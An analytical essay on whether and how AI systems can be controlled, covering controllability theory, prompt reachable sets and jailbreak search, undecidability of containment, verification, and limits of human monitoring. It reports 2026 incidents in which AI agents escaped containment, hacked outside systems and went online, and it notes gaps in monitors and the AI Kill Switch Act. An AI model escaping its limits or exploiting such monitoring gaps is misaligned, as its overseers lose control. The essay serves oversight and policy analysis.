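Control theory defines a system as controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. The state is the set of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines what the system does next. For a cart on a frictionless track, these are its position $p$ and its velocity $v$. Suppose a motor pushes the cart once a second, and each push $u$ changes the velocity:

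$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t$$

A push changes the velocity first and the position a second later. To move a resting cart three metres and stop it there, the motor gives a push of 3 and then a push of −3.

Systems like this follow the rule $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$. Here $x$ is the state, the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes how the input affects it. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed a simple test for them. If the state consists of $n$ numbers, an engineer writes $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on, up to $A^{n-1}B$, side by side. The system is controllable exactly when the resulting matrix has rank $n$, which means that it has $n$ independent columns. For the cart:

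$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (B \;\; AB) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable.

Now suppose the input acts on the position alone, as if someone could lift the cart and put it down elsewhere without changing its speed:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (B \;\; AB) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

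The two columns are identical, so the rank is only 1. The operator can choose the cart's position but cannot slow it down.

Even a system that passes the test may be hard to control in practice. The motor can bring the cart to the three-metre mark at two metres per second, but it can't keep the cart there at that speed. The test also assumes that the pushes can be as strong as necessary, and it shows only that the right pushes exist. To find them, the operator has to know the cart's position and velocity, which is why ISO/IEC TS 8200 requires a system to make its state visible.

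### Which outputs can a prompt produce?

Kalman's test works only for a system with a known, linear rule, in which doubling the push doubles its effect. A language model has no such rule, since changing one word of a prompt may change the whole answer or nothing at all. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes further differences. A language model's state is the text so far, a sequence of separate tokens that grows with each one added, while the cart's state is always two numbers. The user and the model also take turns adding to the text, whereas the motor and the cart's own motion act at the same time.

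Bhargava and colleagues studied the *reachable set*, which contains every output that some prompt can produce from a given starting text. They took passages from Wikipedia and used an algorithm to search for short prompts that would make a model continue with a chosen token. In models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the actual next token at least 97% of the time. When the chosen token was one of the 75 that the model ranked most likely, such prompts could produce it at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

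Someone who searches for the right prompt may therefore easily produce an output that is very unlikely after ordinary prompts. A search can prove that such a prompt exists by finding one, but a failed search does not prove that there is none. The researchers derived a mathematical limit on what prompts can achieve, but only for self-attention, one component of these networks.

Control theory does not take into account who supplies the inputs. Other researchers had already used the same search algorithm to find "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. If customers can steer a bank's chatbot to any answer they like, the chatbot is highly controllable in the engineers' sense, even though the bank has lost control of it. A regulator would want to know which outputs the bank can make the chatbot produce and which outputs nobody can.

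Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, most of whom work at Apple, developed a way to estimate reachable sets without looking inside the model. They choose a property of the output, such as how formal a story is, and divide its possible values into $N$ groups. They then send randomly chosen prompts and record which groups the outputs fall into. With probability $1-\delta$, they will have seen every group that comes up with a probability of at least $p$ if the number of prompts $m$ satisfies:

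$$m \geq \max\left(N,\; \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

To find the controllable set, they repeat this from many conversation openings and keep only the groups they could reach from all of them.

Suppose a tester divides outputs into two groups, safe and unsafe, and wants 95% confidence. She needs 368 prompts to catch groups that come up at least 1% of the time, and about 3.7 million to catch those that come up once in a million. These numbers are close to what the rule of three gives, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a clean test result, in that an attacker can look for the prompts that random sampling misses.

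The models were surprisingly hard to steer in the experiments. The researchers asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models could reach every level within five attempts without examples to imitate. With five examples, two of them could. Larger models did better, but one with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average without examples, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random.

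Results varied widely by task. The language model Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request but poor at matching a level of formality. The best image generator was typically off by three or four when asked for a specific number of objects up to 20. Cheng and colleagues note that their guarantees apply only to the prompts, starting texts and measurements that the tester chose. The experiments suggest that steerability needs checking task by task, but they are weaker evidence of how steerable a frontier model is, because they used far smaller models.

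### The halting argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that some guarantees about an AI system are impossible even for someone who can read its entire program. Their argument uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever.

Turing's result can be proved by contradiction. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever. If the answer is no, it halts. When the contrary program reads its own text, it therefore halts exactly if it does not halt. This is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

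Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from halting to harm:

1. Assume that some procedure correctly determines, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly if T halts on I, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
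4. The procedure for detecting harm would therefore also determine whether T halts on I, and it would do so for every T and I.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the procedure for detecting harm cannot exist either.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or disproved it. A perfect harm detector would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the new program is dangerous.

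The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others do not, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues note that this also applies to the property of being superintelligent, that is, far more intelligent than the most gifted people.

So far, the argument is a proof about all possible programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, because it has to deal with the state of the whole world. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let the machine act, and that even the best possible check would have a small error rate.

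### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet schoolchildren learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers want to verify a particular program, which they can write in a way that makes verification easier.

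Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its requirements, works for restricted kinds of program such as train scheduling, but they think a machine with such restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that even a very capable AI system does not need to run arbitrary programs, and that developers could build one that doesn't run them. This is plausible, but nobody has yet built a highly capable general system of that kind, and the theorem does not settle whether anyone can.

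The ability to run any program also doesn't by itself make a system likely to run a harmful one. A person with a pencil and enough paper can, in principle, carry out any program by hand, but people mostly don't carry out random programs.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. It allows a checker that approves the programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some harmless ones. It would reject the Goldbach program without having to solve Goldbach's conjecture. A regulator might accept such a checker for a system that controls a nuclear plant, though probably not if it rejected nearly every useful system.

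In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no procedure can check an arbitrary model for alignment, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. But they argue that developers can build models with proven alignment by combining operations already proved to be aligned. They also want every model to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps. Today's frontier models are not built from such operations, so the proposal is a way to design different systems rather than check existing ones.

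For an existing language model, size is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Developers can limit the length of an answer so that the model always halts, and in principle someone could try every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof covering them all would have to deal with huge numbers of prompts at once, and a large trained network has few obvious patterns to base such a proof on.

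One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since become evidence for both sides. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, and a "busy beaver" is the machine that runs for the most steps before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. In 2021 nobody knew the busy beaver for five states, because nobody had managed to prove that about 40 of the machines run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that covers all 181,385,789 machines that needed to be considered. The five-state busy beaver halts after 47,176,870 steps.

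No universal procedure can decide whether any given machine halts. The contributors, many of them volunteers, instead wrote many partial procedures, each of which handled a large family of machines. They then proved individually that the last 13 machines never halt. The proof for one of them takes almost 7,000 lines. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, confirmed the whole result.

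So people can answer the halting question for every program in a large, finite collection, even though nobody can answer it for all programs. But the busy beaver value for four-state machines wasn't proved until 1983, and the value for five states took another 40 years. Some six-state machines lead to problems that the researchers believe are mathematically hard. For 748 states, the value cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. These machines are more like a trained network than ordinary software because nobody designed them to be understood.

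*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes a related limit to the amount of information in a case. Any fixed, reliable proof system can describe only a limited amount of information, and an individual case may contain more, however much computing power is available. If so, small, simple components are much better candidates for proof than whole models.

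### Yampolskiy's broader case

Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He notes that nobody has formally proved that such control is possible, and he collects arguments and evidence from several fields suggesting that it is not.

Arguments of this kind vary in strength. The undecidability results are proofs, but they apply to arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy's 2019 argument that a person can't predict every decision of a smarter system is also a proof, but it covers only a forecaster without aids. A finding from another field is only an analogy unless someone shows that AI systems meet its conditions. For example, a chess novice will almost certainly lose to a grandmaster, which suggests that a more intelligent opponent usually wins. But both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system's developers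 decide which tools and accounts it starts with.

Nobody has proved that control is possible, as Yampolskiy observes, but this does not prove it impossible. The lack of a proof matters more for the burden of proof. Someone who thinks developers must demonstrate control before they proceed could accept it as a reason to stop them. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice from 2012 that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances". That advice is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem can establish by itself.

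A system that people cannot fully control may still be partly controllable. For example, people may be unable to direct every decision it makes but still be able to prevent it from reaching a hospital's network. A proof that total control is impossible would not show regulators which partial controls work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to provide such partial guarantees. They think testing alone cannot justify high confidence in very powerful systems. They compare AI today to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

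The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

Suppose that an AI system regulates the pressure in a gas pipe that may burst above 10 bar. The components might look like this:

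- **World model:** The pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar between two checks, whatever the customers do, and it cannot rise while the inlet is closed.
- **Specification:** The pressure never exceeds 10 bar.
- **Safeguard:** A small conventional program overrides the AI system and closes the inlet whenever a check finds 9.5 bar or more.

The proof has two cases. If a check finds less than 9.5 bar, the pressure stays below 10 bar until the next check. If it finds between 9.5 and 10 bar, the inlet closes and the pressure does not rise. So if the pressure starts at 10 bar or less, it never exceeds 10 bar. The proof holds whatever the AI system recommends, so nobody has to understand the system's parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise let developers build the AI system in any way, as long as the verifier can show that the system, or its output, meets the specification.

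One scale ranks verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated testing that keeps changing the inputs to find failures is at level 4. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where a verifier that has run for a limited time can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

Proofs of this kind take a lot of work even for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of it, and they suggest training one that interacts only with a proof-checking program. A person would not have to trust that system or follow its reasoning, because checking a finished proof is far easier than finding it and may take only a few hundred lines of code.

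### When the world model is wrong

If a faulty compressor can raise the pressure by 0.8 bar between checks, the gas pipe may burst even though the proof about it is still valid. The problem is much greater when the world model has to include people, markets or the human body. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

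Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple case, the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the gas controller checks the pressure once a minute and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, that probability is at least 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. These are lower limits because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. Someone still has to estimate $\varepsilon$ separately, because it cannot be derived from a proof about the model.

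They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing because a system needs only one plan that works to cause harm, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. The system's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that no person can inspect.

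Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour and proving that the system is safe across that whole range, which avoids having to predict what any individual will do. But a wide range can make the system useless. For example, a delivery robot may never be allowed to leave the depot if it must be safe even when a pedestrian throws herself in front of it.

Their most general reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testers, too, assume that real use will resemble the tests. But making an assumption explicit helps only if someone checks it, and an impressive proof may make people less inclined to check.

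### When the specification is incomplete

The specification for the gas pipe sets no minimum pressure. The AI system could keep the inlet closed all winter and still meet the specification while a hospital lost its heating. An engineer would quickly notice this and add a minimum. It is much harder to list everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose assistant.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice to take up running is harmful depends on the person's heart health and many other things, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could use something easier to measure, such as the absence of certain words. But a system strongly optimized for a simple measure may satisfy it in ways that defeat the measure's purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

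Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and think that AI systems could help by proposing and criticising specifications. They also point out that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for each part. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit anyone, even though nobody can define precisely when its camera has recognised a pedestrian correctly.

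Proof is most promising in narrow cases, where the required property is already precise. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off-switch. These could remove some of the means of causing harm without anyone having to define harm in general.

### Progress since 2024

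*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Research published since then has made more progress on verifying the software around a model than on verifying the model itself.

*Containment Verification* (2026), for example, presents a method for verifying the interface through which an AI agent acts on the outside world. Each action has a defined type, such as sending a message or writing a file, and the proof shows that the interface permits only actions that meet the specification. This guarantee does not depend on the model's goals.

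The guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through the interface. If the agent can reach the internet some other way, the proof does not cover what it does there. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the software, not directly to the running code. The method can deal only with properties visible in the agent's actions, so it could prove that an agent never pays out more than €500, for example, but not that its emails are truthful.

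A proof can also succeed for a useless specification. If a developer writes a rule about a type of action that never occurs, the agent will always satisfy it, and the actions that matter may go unmonitored. *Containment Verification* recommends an extra check for such empty rules.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying and restricting agents based on language models. The most mature method is runtime monitoring, in which software checks each action while the agent is working. It is the only method that developers have demonstrably used in real products, but it covers only one or a few steps ahead. For example, a monitor might approve ten transfers of €400 to the same fraudster if its rule limits only the size of each transfer.

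The review also finds that software for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. A verifier may then prove, correctly, that the agent follows a rule nobody intended. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing their tasks safely. Two benchmarks from 2025–2026 showed a similar pattern. Melo and colleagues' proposal faces this difficulty too, because harmless operations can combine to cause harm, so the proof must cover the combinations as well as each operation.

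According to the review, no current approach meets all five desired criteria: approving nothing unsafe, recognising everything safe, working for large systems, capturing what people mean, and leaving the agent useful. Because of undecidability, no method can meet the first two together for arbitrary programs, but the other three are mostly engineering problems.

### What a regulator could learn from a certificate

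The proof for the gas pipe would give a regulator two advantages over a clean test result. It would show that the pressure stays at or below 10 bar for every pattern of demand within the model, including patterns no tester had tried. She could also check it with her own program, without having to trust the company or see the AI system's parameters.

She would still need other evidence before approving the system. Measurements from real pipes could show whether the pressure ever rises by more than 0.5 bar between checks. An inspector could find out whether the sensors are accurate, the valve closes, and the company has installed the same software it verified. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. If the company changed the software or connected the pipe to a larger network, it would need to check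 that the proof still applied.

The choice of 10 bar is not part of the proof either. It reflects a standard of acceptable risk, which somebody has to set.

A certificate could help meet some of the legal duties on AI. The AI Act's requirement that overseers can halt a high-risk system in a safe state is fairly precise for a gas controller, so a proof could cover much of it. For a general-purpose model under SB 53, a proof might show that the model can open a network connection only through a monitored interface, if the hardware works and nobody bypasses it. The proof would not show that the model has no hidden objective, or that it could not persuade an employee to open a connection for it.

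If a developer calls a frontier model "provably safe", the regulator should ask exactly which property was proved, under what assumptions, and for which version of the system. No present method can prove that a frontier model's behaviour is safe in general, so a rule requiring such a proof for every system would prohibit all of today's frontier models.

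## How well can people supervise and stop AI systems in practice?

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will behave safely, so companies and lawmakers rely heavily on people to watch AI systems and step in. This works only if the person supervising:

- notices that something is wrong
- understands it well enough to choose a response
- has the time and authority to act
- has a means of stopping the system that works

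If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that providers can meet all four.

The knowledge and power needed to supervise and stop an AI system often belong to different people. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer may know of a weakness that its customers never hear about. The employee who monitors the system usually works for the customer.

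### Experiments on earlier systems

Until about 2023, most of the evidence came from systems that recommended a decision, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, but left a person to make it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human input.

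Green compared these policies with existing experiments on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They often follow bad advice from an algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official who was supposed to correct it. He did not measure what happened in the agencies the policies covered.

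*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference.

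The average combines two opposite patterns. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who were better at the task than the system could apparently tell when to trust it, while people who were worse overruled it when it was right. Showing people the system's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

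AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The pattern is more worrying now than it was in 2024, because fewer people can outperform more capable systems. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary cases. A supervisor who leaves ordinary decisions to the system and only prevents rare disasters could be very useful without improving average accuracy.

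### Overseers of current systems

People still over-rely on automated advice when it comes from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to assess its output critically. The study was small and used written cases, but planting errors is a good way to find out whether a supervisor is contributing anything.

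Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should expect them to become less able to do so.

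Supervising an agent is different from reviewing a recommendation. A doctor who reads a system's recommendation decides whether to follow it before anything happens, but an agent may carry out hundreds of steps while its user does something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it relies more on them noticing problems in time.

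When people must approve every step, they may approve requests without considering them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users approved them without thinking. To find out, someone would have to mix in harmful requests and measure how often users refused them.

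### How much a reviewer can catch

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer checks every action, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. She catches 9 harmful actions and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of her alarms are real. At a minute per action, the review takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

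She is also unlikely to keep catching 90% of the harmful actions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In this example, only 0.1% of the actions are harmful. If she missed 30% of the harmful ones, she would catch 7 instead of 9 in the same number of hours.

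A company can reduce the work in several ways. The figures in this table assume she still catches 90% of the harmful actions she sees and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's time | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 167 hours | 9 | 500 |
| Check a random tenth | 17 hours | 0.9 on average | 50 |
| Check only what software flags | 1.8 hours | 7.2 | 5 |
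| Approve only the 100 gravest actions, at five minutes each | 8.3 hours | 5.4 | 5 |

*Random sampling* prevents little harm, because the reviewer never sees nine out of ten harmful actions. It is better for detecting a problem. The reviewer has about a 61% chance of catching at least one of the ten harmful actions, and a company that samples every week will soon have a reasonable estimate of how common such actions are.

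*Automatic screening* saves the most time. In the table, the software flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, so the reviewer sees 108 actions, of which 8 are harmful. Harmful actions then make up a much larger share of what she sees, which should help her stay alert. But nobody reviews the two harmful actions that the software missed, and these may well be the best disguised. Real software can have similar error rates. Anthropic reported that the screen in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

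*Approval of only the gravest actions* catches fewer harmful actions but can prevent more harm. In the table's hypothetical example, 100 of the actions are hard to reverse, such as large payments and deleted records, and these include 6 of the 10 harmful actions. The agent must wait for approval before each one, so the reviewer can prevent the harm. The other 4 harmful actions go ahead, and people have to repair the damage afterwards. The method fails if someone misclassifies an action or if many small actions add up to a grave one.

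These methods work better together. A bank could require approval for every large transfer, use software to screen the rest, and have a person check a random sample of what the software let through. The bank could use the sample to estimate how many bad transfers the software misses, which it could not learn from the flagged transfers alone. The bank could also plant known bad transfers to measure how many its reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

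### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies went beyond what they were authorised to do on real systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR (2026) investigated with data from OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Seven hundred of these agents took part in the attack. One person spending a minute on each message or file would have needed about 29 working weeks to review them all.

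According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the attack compromised accounts on four services and led to a Senate investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, brought in outside investigators and paused training for two weeks. In a later account, it called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

In another case, nobody could intervene for weeks because nobody had noticed the problem. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

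On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training contacted an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. By OpenAI's account, the training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

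OpenAI had set itself a much shorter limit a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The run on 20 September lasted about five times that limit. It apparently caused little damage, but an agent taking one action every ten seconds could have taken 900 in that time.

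OpenAI also found that people had misunderstood some earlier alerts. Mediafax reports that people sometimes took an agent's failure to obtain the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out, even though it had contacted outside services. OpenAI added further safeguards and paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient.

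Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's models also hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fladgate, lists Google alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that confirmed containment failures. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for slower development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

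### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

These cases prove that agents can get past the limits that leading developers set, and that people can be slow to notice or stop them, but not how often this happens. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be one in a thousand over 30 million agent runs, but one in a million over 30 billion.

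The count is also uncertain. It depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing old activity, so a rise in disclosures may partly reflect more searching. The count also depends on what qualifies as one incident, since the attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one or 700. Axios's figure covers everything from bypassing a guardrail to evading monitoring, and no count includes undetected incidents.

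A regulator could estimate how often incidents occur by asking each company for a random sample of its agents' runs and having independent reviewers examine them. If the reviewers found no incidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate for runs of that kind, but the limit would be twice as high if they could detect only half of all incidents. Companies would have to report training runs, internal tests and customers' use separately, because an agent trying to break into a practice target has far more opportunity to cause an incident than one that books meetings.

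### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not yet agreed on which AI regulation proposals to adopt. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), a Senate bill that would leave companies in control of the switch stalled in September, when a senator objected that such a mandate could cover medical software.

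The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of 13 July, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for the companies the bill covers. Those companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

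After such an incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps, as long as the order was proportionate. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would have to verify that the company had complied. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

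The bill also asks the department to consider measures short of a complete shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving its users to a backup. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, going back to last month's version may be safer than shutting the model down.

Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
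- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The last definition is very broad. It requires neither harm nor difficulty in regaining control, so an agent that briefly pursued the wrong goal and then obeyed its user might qualify.

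### Which systems and incidents it would leave out

The bill would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company with a very capable model could therefore go uncovered for its first year or longer, although the department could change these definitions. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

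A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, using an unreleased model, and the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models also happened during tests. Broadband Breakfast therefore asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The sponsor's text may fit these cases poorly partly because it is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

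A court could read the exclusion more narrowly. One could argue that a test ends when an agent reaches a system whose owner never agreed to take part. Once a company is covered because of the models it sells, its duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include an unreleased model that was expensive enough to develop. Congress could settle both points by excluding only events that stay within the test environment and by stating that the bill covers unreleased models. Without these changes, the bill might not apply to the best-documented failures of 2026.

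The timing of the reports is another weakness. Fifteen days is enough time to investigate an incident properly, but a report filed that late would arrive far too late for an emergency order to stop the incident. In a case like the one on 20 September, the outcome would depend on what the company did in the first few minutes.

### How a company could show that its switch works

The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems, but does not explicitly require them to practise doing so. The department must verify a shutdown after ordering it, by which time a broken switch may already have caused harm. The department has 90 days to write the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. By contrast, Stan reports that an executive order California's governor signed in September directs officials to check regularly that a kill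 switch works.

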